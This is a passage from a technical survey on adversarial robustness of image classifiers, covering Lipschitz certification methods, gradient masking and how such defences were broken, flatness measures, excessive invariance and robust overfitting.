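The toy classifier with score tanh(ax) has its steepest slope, a, at the boundary. With refusal at radius ε, it answers only where |tanh(ax)| is larger than aε. When ε = 0.3 and a = 1, it refuses for |x| up to 0.31, which is almost ideal, because inputs within 0.3 of the boundary aren't robust at that radius. With a = 5, it refuses everywhere, because |tanh(5x)| would have to exceed 1.5 and can never exceed 1. It refuses even at its training inputs, where it is more than 450 times flatter than the version with a = 1 and just as far from the boundary.

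Global robustness with refusal at 0.3 needs a check at only 0.15. With that check, the a = 5 version refuses only for |x| up to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for a = 1. So flattening the ends makes the classifier refuse more inputs, even when the classifier remains useful.

The toy also shows how differently the two kinds of training behave. A slope penalty at the training inputs would increase a without limit. If one trains with the refusal class at ε = 0.3 instead, the loss at each training input is

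log(1 + e^(−tanh a) + e^(0.3a − tanh a)).

The last term comes from the refusal class and grows quickly once a is large. The loss is smallest at a ≈ 1.5, where the classifier refuses for |x| up to 0.32. The boundary hasn't moved in either case, and training against the global bound has only made the scores reflect the distance to it.

### Does a global bound give anything up?

A global bound can never be smaller than the best local one, so it seems bound to certify fewer inputs. For one fixed network this is true. Leino and colleagues prove, however, that it need not be true if training can choose the network. Take any finite set of inputs that a binary classifier handles robustly at radius ε, with certificates from local slope bounds. Inputs with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, by the midpoint argument. Now draw the boundary halfway between neighbouring inputs of different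 classes, and let the new score be

g(x) = ± (distance from x to that boundary) / ε,

with the sign given by the class of the nearest input in the set. Distance to a fixed boundary can't change faster than the input moves, so the slope of g is at most 1/ε everywhere. Every input in the set is more than ε from the boundary, so its score exceeds 1 in size, and the global bound certifies it at radius ε.

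In the earlier example with five training numbers, this gives a straight line that crosses zero at 0.55. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the local and global constants are equal.

This is again the nearest-neighbour rule, which may be wrong on inputs outside the set. The theorem also guarantees only that such a function exists. According to the paper, training may not find a network like it, or the product bound may be too loose to certify it.

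To test whether it works in practice, they compared GloRo Nets with BCP, a method by Lee, Lee and Park (2020) that trains against local slope bounds. The table gives certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data, Euclidean radius | GloRo Net with MinMax | GloRo Net with ReLU | BCP with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
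| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% (99.0%) | 94.6% (98.7%) | 84.7% (93.4%) |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% (97.0%) | 51.9% (92.8%) | 47.9% (92.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 58.4% (77.0%) | 51.0% (67.9%) | 51.3% (65.7%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 0.141 | 22.4% (35.5%) | 15.6% (27.4%) | 20.1% (28.8%) |

With MinMax units, the global method performs better on every dataset. With ReLU, which BCP was designed for, it performs better on MNIST, ties on CIFAR-10 and does 4.5 points worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues write that their ReLU networks outperform or match BCP, which overstates their result on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison shows that global bounds are competitive with local ones, but not that they are better. Certification is also faster with global bounds. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with the GloRo Net, 5.8 seconds with BCP and more than ten hours with randomised smoothing.

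Training against the product also made it a much tighter bound. On MNIST, the bound fell from 54,000 to 2.3, and the steepest slope found by searching was 1.9, or 83% of the bound. The corresponding figures were about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the search missing steeper slopes, since searching gets harder as images get larger. If the steepest slope found were the true maximum, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would rise from 58% to 64%.

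### A penalty that doesn't use the training data

GloRo Nets still depend on the training images, because their loss compares the slope bound with the margins at those images. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) goes further with GROCET, which penalises a quantity that contains no data.

GROCET follows two copies of the network, one with input x and one with input x + v, and bounds the difference between them layer by layer. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit changes by Δ. The unit's output then changes by something between 0 and Δ, whatever its input was before. If Δ lies between −1 and 1, the change in output lies between the lines 0.5Δ − 0.5 and 0.5Δ + 0.5. Passing such lines back through all the layers gives bounds for the whole network,

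A·v + b ≤ F(x + v) − F(x) ≤ C·v + d,

which hold for every x. If no entry of v exceeds ε, the gap between the highest and lowest possible change is

(‖C‖₁ε + d) − (−‖A‖₁ε + b),

and this is the penalty. A batch of training images affects only the ordinary part of the loss.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.001 per pixel, the penalty reduced the bound on the change in one output from 848 to 55.8. Test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%, while accuracy on the training images rose from 71.0% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the ordinary network had a penalty on the size of its weights and the new one didn't. The lost accuracy may therefore have little to do with flatness. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 95.8% to 96.9%, but the bounds hardly changed. These preliminary results from one pair of networks per dataset don't establish how much a data-free penalty lowers accuracy.

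### When a large constant means little

The same work contains good evidence for an objection to bounding sensitivity everywhere. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the guaranteed limit on the change in one output was 848, but the largest change that a PGD attack found over the entire dataset was 1.136. A large global bound may reflect a steep region far from any real image, or just a loose calculation, and neither harms anyone who uses the network only on realistic inputs.

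Leino and colleagues' ordinary MNIST networks illustrate this too. One kept 96.9% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.3, yet its certified accuracy was zero. For the network with the product bound of 54,000, a search around test images found steepest slopes that averaged 17. A local bound close to 17 would have certified far larger distances. Yang and colleagues point out that when classes are well separated, a classifier only needs to be smooth near the data.

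A global constant that is small relative to the margins therefore proves that a network isn't fragile, but a large one is no evidence that it is. I think this objection rules out judging ordinary networks by their global constants. It is weaker against training new networks to have small constants, because the global bound can then be much closer to the slopes near the data. On MNIST, the average slope found near test images was 35% of the global bound in the GloRo Net, compared with 0.03% in the ordinary network. For the GloRo Nets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, it was only 23% and 6%, so a good local bound might still certify more images.

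Nor was the ordinary network very safe near its data. The one with an average local slope of 17 dropped from 99.0% to 45.4% under PGD at radius 1.58, where the GloRo Net kept 81.9%. (The two slopes, 17 and 0.8, are not directly comparable, since one can rescale a network's scores at will.)

### What the certificates cost

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certified results against changes of limited Euclidean length. The table shows the progress of Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, using figures reported by Hu and colleagues. AOL is an almost-orthogonal design by Prach and Lampert (2022), and BRONet, by Lai and colleagues (2025), uses orthogonal convolutions. The last two networks in the table also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model.

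| Network | Unaltered images | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

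At a radius of 36/255 (0.141), LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 23 points higher than the GloRo Net's was in 2021, but certified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows. A designer can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy at larger radii. AOL is more than 13 points less accurate than LipNeXt on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius is almost 6 points higher.

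Adversarial training achieves much higher figures in the same norm. Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, also used artificial images and reached 84.86% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 128/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the same network would do at least as well at 108/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at that radius is 55.8%, at least 29 points lower.

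Certified accuracy can underestimate a network's robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack can overestimate it. Both can be measured on a single network. The GloRo Net for CIFAR-10 kept 69.2% accuracy under PGD and had 58.4% certified accuracy, so about 11% of the images had neither a proof nor a successful attack. On MNIST, this share was about 2% at radius 0.3 and 19% at radius 1.58. Some of the 29-point gap may therefore come from images on which LipNeXt is robust but lacks a proof. The adversarially trained network, which has no proof for any image, might also score lower under a stronger attack, though a 29-point drop would surprise most people in the field.

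The norm matters too. Adversarially trained networks often face changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, while a Euclidean certificate of 108/255 covers changes of just under 2/255 in every pixel. Lipschitz networks that rely on the product of spectral norms are also at a disadvantage when perturbations are measured by the largest change to any pixel, because the product gives a loose bound in that norm.

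The loss of accuracy is larger on ImageNet. The biggest LipNeXt, with two billion weights, classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and had 41.2% certified at radius 36/255. Another, trained for radius 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had 22.4% certified at that radius. By comparison, the penalised Swin Transformer was correct on 77.8% of unaltered images, and Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019 using randomised smoothing, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points over earlier Lipschitz networks trained without artificial images. BRONet, trained with such images, reached 40.7% with about a twentieth of LipNeXt's weights.

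Refusal also has a drawback when classes overlap. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives the example of satellite images that show both a highway and a pasture. The label is close to arbitrary, and a network that must keep a gap between all classes has to refuse some of these images. The paper proposes letting the network answer with a small set of classes, provided that no change within ε alters the set. Suppose the scores are 5, 4.9 and 1, and no gap between two scores can change by more than 1.2 within ε. The second score is only 0.1 below the first, so answering with the first class alone isn't safe. The third is 3.9 below the second, so the network can safely answer with the set of the first two, which gives the user a less precise answer instead of none.

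### How many weights smoothness needs

Part of the cost may be unavoidable for small networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network which fits its training data very closely must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has a great many weights. With n training examples, d input numbers and p weights, the constant must be at least on the order of

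√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each, a network with 10,000 weights has a constant of around 32 or more. To get the limit down to 1, it needs about 10 million weights. Ordinary fitting takes only about n weights, so smooth fitting takes about d times as many.

The result depends on three assumptions. The inputs must come from a distribution under which every smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, as on a high-dimensional sphere, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. The weights must not be enormous, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the output. The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit them more closely than the true function does, so it memorises some of the noise. If the input fully determines the label, as it does for cleanly separated classes,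 the theorem gives no bound.

*Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) addresses the related worry that 1-Lipschitz networks are too rigid to classify well. For any classifier with two separated classes, one can replace the score with the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The new score assigns every input the same class as before and never changes by more than the distance the input moves. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore allows any decision boundary, however complicated, and the margin now equals the exact distance an input can move before its class can change. In the toy classifier, the new score is x.

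The two results are compatible. Bubeck and Sellke require the output to match noisy numerical labels closely, while a classifier's output only needs the right sign, so its scores can be arbitrarily small. There is also no stated limit on the number of weights needed to compute the distance function, which may be far more than a small network has.

Hu and colleagues' experiments only loosely fit the idea that size matters. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. When they enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights without adding images, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 3.5 points, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.6. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding artificial images raised both figures. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as they widened the network. For the full ImageNet training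 set at 224 by 224 pixels, nd is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the number of weights in their largest network. However, the theorem doesn't predict certified accuracy on new images, and ImageNet photographs may vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

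## Does measured flatness show that nearby inputs are safe?

A global Lipschitz bound proves that a network's answer stays the same within a known distance of an input. Most flattened networks have no such proof. Their designers usually measure the loss surface around test images, or attack the images with PGD, and take a flat surface or a failed attack as a sign that nearby inputs are safe. They can be wrong even about inputs very close to a test image.

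### An attack with no gradient to follow

In an appendix, Walter and colleagues describe an extreme case in which they multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 by a factor s of up to 100, as in their experiment on basins. They then attacked the network with ten steps of PGD, each of 2/255 per pixel, within a radius of 8/255. The original network classified 0% of the attacked images correctly, while the network with s = 100 classified 93% correctly, the same as without an attack. Across the values of s they tried, accuracy under attack rose as relative sharpness fell.

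The rescaled networks were no safer than the original. Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the rescaled ones 100% of the time, because rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged.

PGD failed because the softmax was saturated: its probabilities were so close to 0 and 1 that they left almost no gradient. Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by 10. At s = 1, the other class has a probability of about 0.00005, which makes the gradient small but still usable. At s = 100, the lead is 1,000 and the probability is about 10^(−434). The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores zero. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

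Rounding probably matters more here than flatness. When PGD limits the change to each pixel, it normally uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient a billion times smaller leads to the same steps. With two classes, s doesn't affect those signs, so in exact arithmetic PGD would find the same adversarial examples at every s. Walter and colleagues reason that attacks which follow the gradient must fail on a truly flat surface. The loss around the images becomes very flat, but an attacker can completely undo this by dividing the scores by s before computing the loss.

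### Defensive distillation and obfuscated gradients

A well-known defence, defensive distillation, had already failed in much the same way. As *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains, the method divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second at the same temperature, using the first network's predicted probabilities as labels. During training, the second network's scores grow to about T times their usual size to make up for the division. The designer sets T back to 1 when the network goes into use, so the larger scores saturate the softmax.

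In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the scores added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. An existing attack, which tries to produce a chosen wrong class by changing a few pixels, had succeeded only 0.45% of the time against distillation at this temperature. Carlini and Wagner raised its success rate to 96.4% by dividing the scores by T again inside the attack and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although they had adapted it to the distilled one.

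In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner confirm that the gradients of distilled networks mostly round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and they present attacks in three norms that always succeed. But rounding doesn't explain everything, because FGSM still failed after they divided the scores by T, and they couldn't say why.

Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the problem was common. They examined nine uncertified defences from the ICLR conference of 2018, all claiming robustness against attackers who know the whole network. Seven of them relied on making the gradient unusable, and each way of doing so had a remedy:

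- Some defences process the input with an operation that has no useful derivative. The attacker can run the operation as usual but differentiate a smooth substitute.
- Random changes to the input or the network make any single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws.
- In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can vanish or explode. A change of variables lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the chain.

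These attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on unusable gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it, an unlimited radius doesn't reduce accuracy to zero, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and a larger radius doesn't help the attacker. The rescaled ResNet-18 would show several of these signs. Adversarial examples from the original network succeed where PGD fails, and a larger radius doesn't help an attack whose gradient is zero. The random sampling sign could be absent, since sampling might well find no adversarial examples.

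Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a conclusive test, which it isn't.

### Checks that don't need a gradient

Because of this history, many researchers distrust any defence based on small gradients. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge this, but argue that their slope penalty makes networks robust without masking the gradient. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD and three other methods, all of which had worked against networks with masked gradients. One was the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients. For each image, they kept the smallest change that any attack found to fool the network.

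PGD found the smallest change for most images, and one of the other three attacks found it for a significant share. If the penalty had merely rounded the gradients to zero, PGD would have found it for hardly any images.

They also used randomised smoothing to certify a penalised CIFAR-10 network. This is a good test for masking caused by rescaling, because smoothing uses only the classes that the network assigns to noisy copies of an image. Multiplying the last layer by 100 changes none of those classes, so it cannot improve the certificate. The table compares the network's certified accuracy with that of networks that Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues trained specifically for smoothing.

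| Euclidean radius | Ordinary network | Slope penalty | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 53% | 60% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 37% | 43% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 10% | 23% | 38% |

At the two smaller radii, the penalised network comes within 7 points of Cohen and colleagues' network. At radius 1, its certified accuracy is 10%, no better than a classifier would get by giving every image the same class. The certificates apply only to the smoothed version of each network. Low certified accuracy isn't evidence of gradient masking here, since the ordinary network may do badly partly because its training included no noisy images. But gradient masking alone can't produce high certified accuracy.

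Finlay and Oberman's robustness bound is less convincing, because it depends on a sampled estimate of how far the loss can depart from a straight line. For one penalised network, the estimate implied that 80.6% of images were safe from changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, but the attacks left only 75.1% correctly classified. A valid guarantee can't exceed accuracy under attack, so the sampling must have missed some of the steepest rises in the loss.

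These results also apply only to the networks that Finlay and Oberman tested. Fidel and colleagues' second penalty is meant to deny attackers a usable gradient, so a failed gradient attack on a network trained with it would be very weak evidence that nearby inputs are safe.

### Flat on the wrong side of the boundary

Even without masking, a flat surface doesn't show that the network's answer is right. Walter and colleagues followed relative sharpness along the path of a PGD attack, with the same step size and radius as in the masking experiment. Sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept growing and then levelled off. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley".

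The 2024 version of the paper reports this in four architectures. On CIFAR-10, average sharpness began to fall around the third attack step. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images were already in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in very flat ones. A single large step, as in FGSM, often stopped near peak sharpness.

The formula for relative sharpness explains the pattern, because κ is the same for a confident mistake as for an equally confident correct answer. The table shows this for two classes. The margin is the true class's score minus the other's, so it is negative when the network is wrong.

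| Margin of the true class | Confidence factor in κ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| −4 | 0.035 | 4.0 |
| −10 | 0.00009 | 10.0 |

A small κ means that the loss has little curvature, but the loss can still change quickly. At a margin of −10, it rises by almost exactly one for each further unit the margin falls, which is the fastest it can rise. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in the valley, which is true of the loss on the network's predicted label but not of the loss on the true label. Their plots may level off partly because the attack is limited to a radius of 8/255, which it can reach in four steps of 2/255.

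Someone who receives an input of unknown origin doesn't know its true label, so they can compute the loss only with the predicted one. Both the slope and the curvature then suggest that the input is safe. It is safe in the sense that small further changes won't alter the predicted class, but that class is wrong.

Adversarial training moves the flat regions where the classifier is wrong farther from the original input. In the 2024 version of their paper, Walter and colleagues attacked adversarially trained WideResNets with twenty steps of PGD at 12/255. Sharpness peaked later in the attack for networks trained at larger radii, and for those trained above 5/255 the attack stayed in sharp regions. Fifty steps at 24/255 still found flat regions with wrong predictions, though not in every network. In language models, the pattern was weaker, and attacks rarely reached a truly flat region.

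If attacked images end up in unusually flat regions, flatness might help detect them. Walter and colleagues fitted a single threshold on κ to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones, and it classified 92% of them correctly. They describe this as preliminary and didn't test it against an attacker who knows about the threshold.

Such an attacker could probably avoid detection by stopping early. Once the input crosses the boundary, the class is already wrong, and κ falls from its peak almost to zero in the valley, passing through values that are normal for clean images. In the table, margins of 2 and −2 have the same confidence factor. Athalye and colleagues had already broken a method for detecting adversarial examples, one of the seven defences that relied on unusable gradients.

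Tests on labelled images catch confident mistakes, because a misclassified image counts as a failure in robust accuracy however flat the classifier is around it. The risk is that someone measures flatness at an unlabelled input and takes it as evidence that the classifier's answer is correct.

### When the correct label changes

Robust accuracy relies on the correct label staying the same throughout the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when it doesn't. They looked for small changes that make a human read one digit as another but leave the network's answer the same. These errors come from excessive invariance, meaning that the network's output stays flat where it should change.

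For each of 100 MNIST test images, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the test image within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

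At a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Careless labelling can't explain these results, because all the labellers gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered images.

They then tested a network by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the automatic alterations at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as good as guessing. The certificate was mathematically correct because the network's answer stayed the same, but the alterations had changed the correct answer.

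Yang and colleagues found that MNIST classes are far enough apart to allow a robust radius of about 0.37, yet people read some digits differently after changes of 0.3. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the dataset, which doesn't include the edited digits. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them, because its digits are centred and straightened.

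A small example based on theirs shows how a network can be both accurate and excessively invariant. Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of a number a, which is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second number, b, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the sign of a in 99% of the collected data but only about half the time elsewhere. A classifier that uses only b is 99% accurate on the collected data, and changing either number by less than 1 never affects its answer. Yet a change of just over 0.5 to a can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

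Choosing a better radius doesn't fully solve the problem, because the usual norms don't match human perception. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, a change of nearly 1, without changing which digit it is. A change of 0.4 in the right places can turn a 3 into a 5. A network that is robust at 0.3 may fail on the shifted digit, while one that is robust at 1 would still label the resulting 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, since a nearest-neighbour rule using that distance would make no mistakes.

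They also found that training for robustness made networks worse at recognising these changes. Among the automatic alterations at 0.3 that changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training improved agreement, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary one. This gives little reason to prefer the ordinary network, which was wrong on about two thirds of these images and is easily fooled by small changes that don't affect people's answers.

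Gradient-free attacks and certificates can't detect when altering an input changes its correct label, because both are based on the original label. Someone has to look at the altered inputs and label them again.

The problem is probably less severe for photographs at commonly used radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 per pixel reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, where the usual radius is 8/255. For ImageNet, they cite a pattern of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain, while robustness tests there typically use 4/255. On MNIST, however, even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the altered digits.

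## Does protection at training inputs carry over to new inputs?

Even when the correct label is constant throughout the ball around an image, training can directly flatten the classifier only around its training examples, while users care about new images. If protection doesn't carry over to new images, flattening gives "only local" robustness in the sense that the classifier is robust at only some inputs.

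A new input close enough to a training example inherits some of its protection. If the classifier predicts the same class everywhere within radius R of the example, an input at distance d < R keeps that class under any change smaller than R − d, because the changed input is still within R of the example. This protects images very little. The two closest MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in their most different pixel, and training on MNIST rarely uses a radius above 0.3. If test images are about as far from the training images, they inherit no protection this way, and any they have must come from what the network learned in general.

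New inputs have some protection. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3. The attack failed on 90% of the test images that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, at radius 8/255, it failed on 62%.

### Robust overfitting

Much of the protection can fail to carry over from training images to test images. Stutz and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Under AutoAttack, the network's robust accuracy was 89.3% on training images and 37.2% on test images.

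Part of this gap opens late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, it peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. After that, the loss on attacked training images kept falling while robust accuracy on test images got worse. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training seldom behaves this way, and engineers usually train for as long as is practical.

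The table gives robust accuracy on test images under PGD, at its best point and at the end of training.

| Data, radius | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Using the test images to choose the best stopping point overstates the result slightly. When Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at its best point on the test images.

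Stopping early matched most of the improvements that other researchers had reported. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking part of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy at their best point, but they also overfitted.

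Early stopping raised the robust test accuracy of Stutz and colleagues' network from 37.2% to 45.4%, which still leaves more than half of the test images unprotected.

### A network that is flat only around its training examples

A network can be fully robust on its training set and have no extra robustness anywhere else. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* shows this with a simple construction. Take an ordinary classifier that is accurate but easy to fool, and patch it:

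- within ε of a training example, return that example's label;
- everywhere else, return the ordinary classifier's answer.

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, patches with different labels never overlap, so the patched classifier resists every attack within distance ε of a training example. Nearly all new images lie outside the patches, where the classifier is as accurate as before and just as easy to fool.

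The paper proves that a ReLU network can imitate the patched classifier with roughly N × D more weights than the ordinary one, where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of values in each input. This product, which also appears in Bubeck and Sellke's law, is about 150 million for CIFAR-10. But the paper also proves that for some data distributions with well-separated classes, any network that is robust on nearly all new inputs needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with D.

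This is consistent with the proof by Yang and colleagues that separated data always allow a robust classifier, because a network that computes the distance to each class may have to be enormous. Patching needs a much smaller network, so a training method that rewards only robustness on the training set might well end up with something like patching. But the exponential result is for a worst case, and its proof doesn't show that photographs resemble that case.

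Even robustness on the training set takes a fairly large network. In the paper's experiments, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 reached 64.2% robust accuracy on its training images at the smallest width, and 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6% at two, five and ten times that width. On MNIST, the three smallest networks gave every image the same class after adversarial training, although ordinary training could make them accurate. The gap between training and test robustness stayed large until the largest network sizes, where it began to narrow.

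The paper also uses artificial data to analyse how training could lead to memorisation. Each input consists of several patches of numbers. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can only weaken the signal. A two-layer network first learns the signal until it classifies unaltered inputs correctly. The attack leaves so little of the signal that learning more of it barely reduces the loss. The network then reduces the loss by memorising the noise in each training example, which doesn't help on new inputs because their noise is different.

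This theorem assumes a very strong attacker, who removes at least nine tenths of the signal when a patch contains 100 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack radius is less than a third of what the separation between the classes allows. In the accompanying simulation, the signal length and the attack radius are both 10, so the attacker can erase the signal completely and no classifier could beat guessing on new inputs. The simulated network's robust accuracy was 100% on training data and 17.5% on test data, but this gap is not evidence that training missed a robust solution, because none existed.

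### Flat on the training data, steep elsewhere

The same paper measured the steepest slope of the loss within various distances of real training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, the loss on both datasets was flat up to the training radius and very steep beyond it. As training on CIFAR-10 went on, the steepest slope inside the training radius fell for training images but rose for test images, as one would expect if the network was flattening the loss only around its training examples.

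A bound in the paper connects these slopes to robust overfitting. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss within ε of an input, averaged over the data distribution (the paper's "global flatness", for which a high value means steep). With high probability,

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + C · N^(−1/(D+2)) · G,

where C is an unspecified constant. In principle more data tightens the bound, but for images the effect is negligible. With the 50,000 training images and 3,072 input numbers of CIFAR-10, the factor containing N is 0.996. Halving it would take 2^3074 times as many images. So the bound really says that the gap is at most some constant times G. A small G guarantees a small gap, but a large G doesn't force a large one.

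The paper also presents a result as a lower bound on the gap, proportional to ε times the average slope at the inputs themselves. But this result compares the loss on attacked test inputs with the loss on unaltered test inputs, rather than comparing test inputs with training inputs. It confirms that attacks do more damage where the loss is steep, but doesn't explain why the loss should be steeper at new inputs.

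In the CIFAR-10 measurements, G and the gap rose together during training. Both could have risen just because the network was growing more confident, since confidence shrinks the gradient of the loss only where the network is right. If a network gets all its attacked training images right but many attacked test images wrong, its loss will be flatter on the training images, even if its scores are equally steep on both sets.

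Stutz and colleagues found that late in training, the robust loss on test images rose to about 4, although guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Most of the excess came from images that the network misclassified even without an attack. The test loss can therefore rise sharply without a comparable increase in the number of images an attacker can exploit. Robust accuracy also fell, so the overfitting is real, but the loss probably makes it look worse than it is.

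### Smoothness near the training examples

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) gives a theoretical argument that protection at training inputs carries over to new inputs. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Ma and Ying prove that SGD can settle stably only at solutions where the output isn't too sensitive to the weights, and that larger learning rates and smaller batches make this limit stricter. They then use this result to limit how sensitive the output is to the inputs.

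The transfer works because the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, which has size ‖g‖·‖x‖. The gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg, which has size at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖. Therefore

input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × weight gradient.

In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the norm of the first-layer weights, ‖W₁‖, levelled off at about 2.3. For an image of norm 10, the input gradient would then be at most 0.23 times the weight gradient. The bound is looser when the input's norm is smaller or the first-layer weights are larger.

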